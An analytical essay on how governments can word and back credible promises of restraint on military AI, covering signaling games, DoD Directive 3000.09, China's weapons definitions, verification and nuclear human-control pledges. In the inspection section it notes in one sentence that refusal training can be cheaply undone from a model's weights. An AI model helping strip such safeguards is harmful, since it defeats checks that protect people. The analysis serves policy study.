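A spokesperson can answer a company within a day only if the government has already decided what its words mean, and some governments prefer to leave the meaning open. A rival could take "We will use military AI responsibly" to mean that there will be limits, while an ally could assume there will be none. Both would learn more from a text that names the systems, the uses and a starting date, but critics could also quote that text against the government later.

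### When giving nothing away pays

The two-audience test shows when audiences can believe an honest public statement, but Farrell and Gibbons found that a sender sometimes does better by leaving them uncertain.

In the mutual-discipline example, a sender who is honest in public gets a payoff of 3 if sincere (4 from the rival and −1 from the ally) and 1 if insincere (−2 from the rival and 3 from the ally). If both audiences think the sender is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, the average payoff is 2.

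A silent sender's payoff depends on what each audience does when it thinks restraint is 50 per cent likely. Suppose the rival holds back whenever it puts the likelihood above 25 per cent, as it would if it gained three times as much by holding back alongside an honest sender as by racing against a dishonest one. Suppose also that the ally hedges only above 75 per cent. At 50 per cent, the rival holds back and the ally keeps relying on the sender. A sincere sender gets its 4 from the rival without alarming the ally, and an insincere sender gets its 3 from the ally without provoking the rival, so the average payoff is 3.5.

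Farrell and Gibbons call this the incoherent case, because the uninformed audiences act on opposite beliefs. Both are rational, since they fear different mistakes. Their example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If each would stay for an even chance of promotion, the boss keeps both by saying nothing and loses one by telling the truth. Similarly, a government that plans to run a highway through one of two neighbourhoods may want the residents of both to keep investing.

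With the thresholds reversed, the rival holds back only above 75 per cent and the ally hedges above 25 per cent. At even odds, the rival races and the ally arms itself. A sincere sender loses 1 and an insincere one loses 2, so the average payoff is −1.5. The table also shows the two mixed cases.

| Rival holds back above | Ally hedges above | What they do if they learn nothing | Sincere sender gets | Insincere sender gets | Average |
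|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | Rival holds back, ally relies | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 25% | Rival holds back, ally hedges | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 75% | Rival races, ally relies | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 25% | Rival races, ally hedges | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Honest public statement | | | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Vagueness works better than honesty only in the top row, where both audiences give the sender the benefit of the doubt. A fearful rival will take vague wording to mean that the sender is cheating, and a fearful ally will take it to mean abandonment.

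Even trusting audiences stay in the top row only while their belief in restraint is between 25 and 75 per cent, and a government's conduct can push it outside that range. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants this new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Suppose the rival and the ally both read the memo and lower their estimates of American restraint from 50 to 20 per cent. The rival then races, and silence is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 1.4 for an honest statement.

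### Words that carry several meanings

In the model, a vague statement leaves everyone equally uncertain, but diplomats often want a sentence that the rival takes as a promise and the ally as a reassurance.

*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993), by the political scientists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell, examines how Cosimo de' Medici used ambiguity to keep the support of groups that distrusted one another. Cosimo dominated Florence from 1434 with the backing of old patrician families and newer merchant families. He said little in public, and his actions were open to several readings, so each group could think he was on its side. Padgett and Ansell call such behaviour multivocal. It worked partly because the Medici mostly married into the patrician families and did business with the newer ones, and the two groups had few ties through which to compare impressions.

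Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, has used the idea to explain why no coalition formed to stop Prussia's rise. When Prussia and Austria fought Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein in 1864, Bismarck could present the war to conservative powers as a defence of existing treaties and to German nationalists as a defence of Germans under Danish rule. Goddard argues that Prussia seemed restrained because it appealed to principles the other powers already accepted, which also left them without good grounds for resisting. Prussia could not keep this double meaning after the victory, because someone had to govern the two duchies. By 1866 it was at war with Austria, partly over who that should be.

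A state that declares restraint on AI can't count on Cosimo's advantage, because officials in Beijing, Tokyo and Washington all read the same text within minutes. The wording can still stay ambiguous if nobody wants to press for clarification. An ally facing a huge bill for rearmament has a reason to accept the reassuring interpretation without asking for a definition. But the declaring state will eventually have to deploy a system or cancel it, and its choice will fit only one of the interpretations.

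### Conversations that observers can hear

Two speakers can also keep an observer from objecting without using ambiguous words. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2021) gives the example of two managers deciding whether to open a mine. One knows its economic benefit and the other its environmental cost, and each figure is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1. The managers want to go ahead unless the cost exceeds the benefit. The public hears everything they say and will object unless there is at least an even chance that the benefit exceeds the cost. If the managers read out their figures, the public would object whenever the two were equal, which is a third of all cases.

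So they take turns and reveal only what the other needs.

1. If the benefit is ½, the first manager says so. Her colleague rejects the mine if the cost is 1, and otherwise approves it without giving the figure.
2. If the benefit is 0 or 1, she asks what he thinks. He approves at once if the cost is 0.
3. If the cost is higher, he tells her only that it isn't low. She then approves if the benefit is 1 and rejects if it is 0.

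When the managers approve a mine, the public knows only that the project is equally likely to be good or a tie, so it has no grounds to object. The managers still approve every mine they wanted.

Two allied governments could talk this way about whether a new targeting system breaks a declared limit, if one knows what the system can do and the other knows how its own forces would use it. A legislature could obtain the full transcript and still be unable to show that they knowingly broke the limit, so publishing the records of such meetings is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The method needs enough clearly permissible cases to hide the doubtful ones among. It also depends on the speakers choosing how the conversation runs, so a legislature that wants a real answer should ask each government to answer fixed questions in writing before they confer.

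### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American wording on autonomous weapons comes from an instruction to the Pentagon's own staff, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Foreign governments read it as a statement of American policy, but its stated aims include making failures less likely and less harmful, which is more an engineering concern than a diplomatic one. In June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which dates from 2012, and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, so anyone borrowing from the directive should first check which version is in force. The wording below dates from January 2023.

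Its central sentence requires the Pentagon to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Almost every part of that sentence is open to interpretation.

The US government explained in a paper for UN talks in 2018 that the word **"appropriate"** is flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The same word can therefore cover a ship's gun that must stop a missile in seconds and a drone that searches for one man all afternoon. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the word has lacked a clear definition.

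The 2018 paper distinguished **"human judgment"** from manual control. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

The directive requires designers to make judgment possible, but it does not require an officer to exercise it before each strike. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would go further by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise" judgment.

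**Weapon systems.** The Pentagon left autonomous cyber capabilities out of the directive. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, said that other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The directive also leaves out decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that this omission rests on the mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still authorises the attack. By the time that person sees a ranked list of targets, the software has already selected what is on it, and there may be no time to check.

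Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, with a named individual accountable for each engagement and operators carefully reviewing every AI-generated target at each stage. CSIS would instead do this by treating the whole AI-enabled chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

Different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons" and routinely confuse narrower classes, such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A rival and an ally could therefore expect the same limit on "autonomous weapons" to cover different systems.

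The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't ban any weapon, as an official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023) said when the current wording came out. Outsiders could learn what "appropriate" means from which systems passed or failed, but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon won't discuss the review of any particular system.

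There are reasonable arguments for leaving the phrase loose. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who expects new technology to overtake any such policy within six months, and reports Horowitz's view that the directive was written to adapt. The Senate committee tried to keep the flexible phrase and add firm requirements. Under its draft, operators must be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A rival could learn much more from those requirements than from the word "appropriate". The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

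### China's ban on use

China's wording is far more exact, and commits it to very little. In April 2018 its delegation to the UN talks in Geneva said it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. In a position paper that month, China gave such weapons at least five characteristics:

- they carry enough explosive, or have other means, to kill;
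- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all of these characteristics to count, so adding an off switch could take almost any system outside the definition. The laws of war already forbid weapons with the fourth characteristic, and China's proposed ban would in effect have covered only weapons that no competent military would want.

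Campaigners for a treaty could still add China to the states that favoured a ban, with a footnote about development, while the Chinese armed forces gave up nothing. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, described this at the time as strategic ambiguity. Each criterion was fairly clear on its own, so the ambiguity lay in the difference between the headline and the definition.

In a 2022 working paper, China revised the position by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have essentially the same five characteristics as in its earlier position. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time. The revision made it clearer to the Chinese military what it could build, but gave other states little more protection.

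A real attack shows how little either government's wording rules out. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. According to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets within an area that people had selected. An American lawyer could say whoever chose the area and launched the swarm had exercised appropriate judgment. A Chinese diplomat could say the drones weren't fully autonomous weapons, since nothing suggests they taught themselves new abilities. When Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in November 2026, states were about to decide in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had no agreed definition of these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) had noted in March.

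### How ambiguity goes wrong

Problems with wording often show up first in translation. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between Washington and Beijing, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren*, which can also mean "recognise", and American officials told the Senate that they would hold to the English text. Both governments have tolerated the difference since, but it resurfaces in serious arguments about Taiwan. A drafter can check for such differences before publication by having someone who hasn't seen the original translate the foreign version back.

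Readouts, the accounts governments publish of their own meetings, can diverge in the same way. For instance, a limit on "major military actions" lets each side decide afterwards which actions were major.

A leak is more damaging because it suggests that the public version was a trick. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (June 2026), a story for Chinese readers from the Russian state agency Sputnik, relayed Western reports about an internal American targeting doctrine. Humans initiate actions under current rules. The doctrine reportedly foresaw a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That move would not contradict "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a Chinese official who had taken the phrase to mean that a person would always act first could easily feel deceived, even though Washington had never promised that.

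Officials cause similar confusion, without any leak, when each explains a policy differently. In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) sets his remark beside a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which questioned officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know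 whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if Pentagon officials treat soft wording as optional, foreign generals have little reason to treat it as binding.

Some audiences assume the worst before there is any new wording to read. A week after Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks to American troops, allies and partners if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Gallego was behaving like the fearful ally in the table, and a vaguer text would confirm his suspicion.

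Governments often try to make up for a vague declaration by privately assuring the rival that the limit is real and the ally that it changes nothing. With the payoffs used here, neither audience has reason to believe a private assurance. Farrell and Gibbons expected this pattern, in which a sender refuses to commit itself in public but willingly makes meaningless statements in private. The assurances therefore gain the sender nothing, and they create two contradictory documents that someone could leak.

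### One declaration written twice

Suppose a minister brings in a draft that reads, "We will keep humans in control of military AI." Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that policymakers should name the exact systems they mean, since the problems of software that recommends targets are not those of a drone that picks its own. On that advice, a precise version might read:

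> From 1 July 2027, if AI has selected a person as a target, our forces will attack that person only after a named officer has approved the target. This covers target lists produced by software and weapons that find their own targets. It does not cover research and development, defence against incoming missiles and drones, or systems our allies operate.

A vague version might read:

> Our forces will use AI responsibly, with appropriate human judgment over the use of force and in keeping with our commitments to our allies.

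The precise version helps legislators most, because they can ask for the officers' names. Suppliers of targeting software learn that they must build in an approval step. An ally worried about missile defence has its exemption in writing instead of relying on a telephone call. The rival learns what will change and when, but it also learns that research continues, so it may reasonably fear a quick reversal. The commanders lose some freedom, and the exemptions show an enemy where the sender thinks it needs speed.

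The vague version suits commanders, who can go on as before, and suppliers, who needn't change a product. It suits an insincere government even more. In the top row of the table, being vague instead of honest raises such a government's payoff from 1 to 3, and a sincere one's from 3 to 4. The audiences do worse. With gains of 3 and 1 for acting correctly in the two states, the payoffs that give thresholds of 25 and 75 per cent, each audience averages 2 if it learns the truth and 1.5 if it doesn't. If both audiences are fearful, their averages are the same, but the sender also loses from vagueness, so everybody is better off with the precise version.

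A drafter seldom knows for certain which kind of audience is listening. Ignoring mixed cases, let t be the chance that both audiences are trusting and will stay that way. The vague version is worth 3.5t − 1.5(1 − t). This exceeds the 2 from an honest statement only if t is above 70 per cent. Tokyo is already anxious about American summits and the Pentagon is building a command for autonomous warfare, so an American drafter in December 2026 would struggle to justify that much confidence.

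## Add costs and conditions that make the promise believable

An insincere government can copy even the most precise declaration word for word, because publishing it requires no sacrifice. A sender can make its promise harder to copy by giving something up, but part of the loss often falls on others. If Washington withdrew an AI-guided radar from an ally's territory, the ally would lose some of its protection. If it delayed the training of new models, companies would lose revenue. Either step might convince the rival, but it might also give the ally or the companies a reason to lobby against the declaration.

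### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costs by when the sender pays them and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

- **Sunk costs** fall at once and never come back. An example is the cost of building a nuclear base in another country to show that one will defend it.
- **Installment costs** fall later, whatever the sender does. Quek estimates that running one such base in a NATO country costs about $260 million a year.
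- **Tied-hands costs** fall later, and only if the sender breaks its word. A leader who makes a public promise may lose votes by abandoning it.
- **Reducible costs** fall at once, but the sender can recover them by doing what it said. A government that threatens war can build bomb shelters, which save it losses if it does fight.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. The evacuation and the hospital order were reducible costs, because they would have made a war less damaging to the United States. A promise of restraint instead needs a cost that the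 sender recovers by holding back, such as a refundable deposit.

One weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop incurring them. A government that promises ten years of inspections can stop funding them in the third year, so Quek suggests that some installment costs need a penalty for stopping.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. The threat's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

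| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Rise from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

The increases in score are more informative than the scores themselves, since threats that cost nothing scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded them. At a cost of 2, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. With the other three kinds, average scores were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though chance could explain the difference. A government that accompanies a declaration with a small gesture whose cost it can't recover may therefore be wasting its money.

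These participants were members of the public judging threats between unnamed countries, and promises may be harder to believe than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a state determined to fight can often signal this without losing anything, because it means to fight anyway. A well-meaning state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove its intentions. Many well-meaning states hesitate to take that risk, so a hostile state that also avoids it doesn't stand out.

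### Who sees the cost and who pays it

CSET gives examples from AI for each kind of cost. The table lists one example of each kind and adds who could see the cost, who would bear it, and who might turn against the declaration as a result.

| Kind of cost | AI example | Who can see it | Who pays | Possible new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | Everyone sees the promise, but few would see a breach | A leader caught breaking it | Commanders who want new systems quickly |
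| Sunk | Large new testing facilities | Anyone with a budget document or a satellite | Taxpayers | Legislators with other uses for the money |
| Installment | Continuing accounts of the AI chips in data centres | Whoever receives the accounts | Cloud companies and chip owners | Those companies and their customers |
| Reducible | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Specialists with access to the models | Developers, and users if the models perform worse | Suppliers, and armed forces that want the strongest model |

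The testing facilities are easy to see but prove little, because a government that secretly planned to build autonomous weapons would need them too. Interpretable models are better evidence of restraint, because a government that means to supervise its systems closely recovers some of the investment in interpretability through fewer accidents and easier checks, while one that plans to let them run unsupervised recovers less. But the investment that best distinguishes honest governments is also the hardest for a rival to see, because a foreign general can't judge a model's interpretability from outside.

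The earlier two-audience example shows how much it matters who bears the cost of a declaration. In one version, an insincere sender bluffed because its ally's reliance was worth only 1 to it. Being believed in that version is worth 3 to a sincere sender and 1 to a bluffer, so if declaring restraint costs more than 1 and less than 3, only the sincere sender gains by declaring. Now suppose the sincere sender withdraws the radar at a cost of 1.5, and the ally responds by restricting American access to a base, which costs the sender another 2. The sender would end up with 3 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it would not declare. If the 1.5 had come from its own budget instead, it would have gained 1.5.

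### A promise not to threaten another state's survival

A promise is hardest to believe when it concerns power the sender does not yet have. Patell and Guest consider an America that may soon have AI systems better than people at most or all cognitive tasks. Such systems might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. A rival that expected this might attack first. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other states, or "trample" them, even if America could easily do it. This definition would still allow America to build the systems.

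This promise is difficult to believe for two reasons. First, AI could shift power so much that today's penalties become trivial. A fine of $100 billion looks severe now, but it might matter little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Second, good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a government would act once nobody could constrain it. Yoder makes the same point about rising powers in general, which have a strong incentive to cooperate until they are strong enough to stop.

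The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Voters may replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

Patell and Guest work through the consequences in a series of short games between State A, which is developing the AI, and State B, its rival.

1. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal with a cost attached.
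2. State B sees the signal and either attacks at once, which costs each side c, or waits.
3. If B waits, A acquires the decisive advantage. An aggressive A gains V by using it, and B then loses L, which is more than c. A restrained A gains nothing from using it. If A leaves B alone, both get zero, apart from what A spent on the signal.

Let c be 10, V be 30 and L be 50.

A restrained A will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive A will accept up to 40, because it avoids the same attack and also gains 30 later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive A would therefore deter the restrained A too. Sunk costs worked in the radar example because the sincere sender had more to gain from being believed. Here the aggressive A has more to gain, so both sunk costs and installment costs fail.

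A tied-hands cost is a penalty that A incurs only if it uses its advantage. If the penalty is 30 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using its advantage against B, so both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. In this pooling equilibrium, B never learns which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A signal can expose an aggressive A only in the unusual case where A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused and the penalty is at least 40.

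A reducible cost works like a deposit. State A hands over something valuable at the start and gets it back by leaving B alone. As with tied hands, the deposit must be worth at least V. But Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising in practice, because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise. Most tied-hands costs are damage to a leader's reputation, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country profits. Foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that has become dominant.

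Now suppose there is a chance p that a restrained A turns aggressive, with no penalty to deter it. Waiting then gives B an expected loss of 50p, so B waits only if p is at most 20 per cent. A penalty of 30 would also deter A after it turned aggressive, unless dominance had become worth more than 30 to it. That is quite possible, because A has to set the penalty before anyone knows how much dominance will be worth.

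### Why uncertainty helps

In these games B is certain that A will get its decisive advantage. Real rivals can doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will acquire it, or that it would use it against them. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would acquire it if so, which makes 25 per cent overall. With the same payoffs, Beijing then prefers waiting unless it thinks the United States is more than 80 per cent likely to use the advantage against it. A promise that only modestly lowers Beijing's estimate of American hostility could be enough to make it wait. If Beijing expects to catch up within a few years, the promise also needs to last only that long.

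There are good reasons to doubt that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, the political scientist who introduced the distinction between sunk costs and tied hands to the study of foreign policy, sets them out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In a disarming first strike, thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse them. A near-perfect missile defence would have to deal with decoys, unpredictable flight paths and smuggled warheads. Fearon therefore expects nuclear states to stay very hard to conquer, however rich or clever their rivals become.

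This argument should reassure China more than Japan or Taiwan. Fearon thinks advanced AI could still help a state take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, for example by improving China's targeting of American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American official who used his reasoning to reassure China would remind Japan and Taiwan how much they depend on American protection.

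The danger also depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He advises the leading state not to oversell AI's military power to an insecure rival, but admits that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment.

### Deposits, locks and oversight

Patell and Guest call the deposit an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. They see three difficulties with this arrangement.

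The first question is when to return the assets. If the date is fixed, an aggressive government can wait until it gets them back and then attack. One answer is to deposit something America can keep using, such as AI chips housed in a country it doesn't control. America would use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if America broke its word.

The second difficulty is the amount. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any legislature to approve, and AI-driven growth could make even a huge sum relatively small. The third is theft, since a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack, which would force the United States to strike two targets at once.

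The chip deposit would create new opponents. Private companies own most of the chips and would lose them because of a president's decision. The host would become a military target. Rivals would hardly trust a close American ally to destroy American property, while a more neutral host would worry American security officials.

A state could also limit the weapons themselves. Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that shut down important American assets when sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar design, in which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. But sensors can be fooled, and restricting some weapons reassures nobody if the rest of the arsenal is unrestricted. Patell and Guest accept that such ideas are far outside current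 politics.

Their nearer-term suggestions are more modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could give Congress fuller reports on its most secret programmes. Congress could also require consultation before any first strike, but the law would have to be worded to cover AI-enabled strikes. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

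Stricter rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire. A rival might infer that the United States expects to have such weapons soon, and speed up its own work or consider attacking first.

### Whom other proposals reassure

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a different kind of promise, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to pre-emptively attack each other's AI development. He was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival that nears AI dominance. Mazarr would support the pledge with better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, continued investment and a large effort to make society more resilient.

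The pledge would reassure Beijing about its data centres, while American companies could keep building and allies would lose no protection. But Beijing would also see more American spying and more hidden or dispersed computing, which look much the same whether a country is preparing to survive an attack or to launch one. Mazarr's case depends on AI power arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. That assumption looks less safe after Amodei's September warning about AI speeding up its own development.

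*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Companies and allies could easily support this. The rival might accept stronger data centres but see the new military capabilities as preparations to attack. People who want slower AI development would gain nothing from the strategy.

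CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" to describe a foreign policy rather than limits on AI. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen want the United States to reduce its military commitments abroad, invest in its economy, loosen regulation for AI companies and replace some traditional alliances with economic partnerships. They do not regard Chinese progress in AI as an existential threat. Beijing would welcome much of this, as would American companies and voters tired of foreign wars. An ally that fears abandonment would find this policy the most alarming of these proposals, even though it does not ask the United States to give up any AI capability. A drafter who uses the word "restraint" should therefore tell allies that it refers to AI and not to their defence.

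Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware or safety protocols. Rivals could then see more of what each other was deploying, and companies that joined could gain access to government contracts and other lucrative markets. Smaller companies and excluded states, including American allies that expected to join, would have reason to object.

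### Make the promise reciprocal

A government can promise to hold back for as long as its rival does the same. Allies and domestic critics then have less to fear, because the government will not be holding back alone. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and a reciprocal promise has both features.

An insincere government risks little by making such an offer if it expects a refusal, because it never has to hold back and can blame the rival for the failure. A sender could show that it means the offer by holding back alone for a fixed period, such as six months, and continuing only if the rival follows. But that would bring back some of the ally's alarm, and in a close race the sender's own legislators might not accept six months.

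Reciprocal promises can also collapse by mistake. If each of two governments has a 10 per cent chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other has cheated, and these errors are independent, the arrangement has a 35 per cent chance of lasting five years. A sender can reduce this risk by requiring talks before it withdraws, though a government that really was cheating would use the talks to gain time.

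### Narrow the scope

A limit on one use of AI leaves allies with most of their protection and companies with most of their market. It can also be easier to check. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that must determine whether its country is under attack with one that only has to determine its own location. An enemy or a dishonest operator could fool the first in many ways. A lock that stops a missile from working inside a particular country's airspace has the second, much simpler task.

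A narrow promise may leave the rival almost as frightened as before. Suppose Beijing sees four ways in which American AI could defeat it, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34 per cent. If Washington credibly gives up one, the chance falls only to 27 per cent, still above the 20 per cent at which B preferred to attack in the example. General-purpose models make this worse, because a model that refuses to design one weapon may still help with research that leads to another.

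The rival also has to guess why the sender chose that limit. Yoder shows that states with hostile aims want their cooperative acts to seem to address whatever matters most to the other side. A government might therefore give up a system it never wanted and present this as a sacrifice. The rival will learn more if the sender limits something its own commanders have asked for, although those commanders will oppose the limit.

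### Let outsiders check

Inspection makes a declaration more credible, but AI is hard to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe explain why by comparing it with nuclear power. Inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft, because nuclear technology sits in its own specialised buildings. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military versions can be nearly identical. To confirm a limit, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. That information could also expose military weaknesses or help a commercial competitor.

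Inspecting the known systems would not be enough because, as Patell and Guest point out, the rival must also believe there are no secret ones, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a model that passes inspection may later behave differently.

Companies fear that verification would expose their trade secrets, and the armed forces fear it would reveal how they fight. Inspectors in Washington may also learn about the defences of an ally that runs the same software. Even from a count of chips, which reveals nothing about algorithms, the rival would learn which data centres to attack. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse some of that infrastructure for this reason, so a government that follows his advice will find it harder to prove its restraint.

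A sender can limit the damage by letting outsiders check conduct instead of technology. The precise declaration drafted earlier promised that a named officer would approve every human target selected by AI. A government could add:

> Every three months, we will give a jointly chosen inspector the time and place of each such attack and the name of the officer who approved it. If we miss a report, we will stop buying targeting software until we deliver that report. This commitment lasts until July 2029, and we will renew it if our rival adopts the same limit.

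The inspector would learn where and how often the forces attack, but nothing about how the software works. Commanders would still object during a war, when last month's locations could help the enemy. Delaying the reports by a year would make them less useful to the enemy, but a dishonest government would then have a year before anyone could catch it. Allies would need a say over reports on joint operations.

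The reports are an installment cost, and the ban on purchases ties the government's hands. As drafted, however, the ban would punish the supplier when the defence ministry fails to send a report, so the supplier would have a strong reason to fight the declaration. Taking the penalty from the ministry's budget instead would put the loss on the people who can prevent it.

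## Judge declarations of human control over military AI

Since 2022, many governments have promised to keep humans in control of some military uses of AI, usually in a sentence or two, with no penalty for breaking the promise. None has yet promised quarterly reports on its AI-assisted attacks. Five questions drawn from the earlier steps help to judge promises of human control.

1. Who loses if everybody believes it? Those who lose have a reason to fight the promise, and if nobody loses, it may not change much.
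2. Would an insincere government say the same thing?
3. Could an outsider describe an act that would break it?
4. Do the published versions match, across languages and across the governments that agreed to them?
5. What does the sender pay, and would an insincere sender pay it too?

A promise that does badly on the second and fifth questions can still be worth having if the sender has its own reasons to keep it. The promises about nuclear weapons are the main example.

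### The nuclear pledges

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to say the same, as The News International reported. Six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a shorter version when they met in Peru, and both governments included it in their readouts of the meeting.

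The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these pledges and several others.

| Who | When | What humans will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
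| US Congress | Defence act for 2025 | The "positive human actions" needed to carry out a president's decision |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
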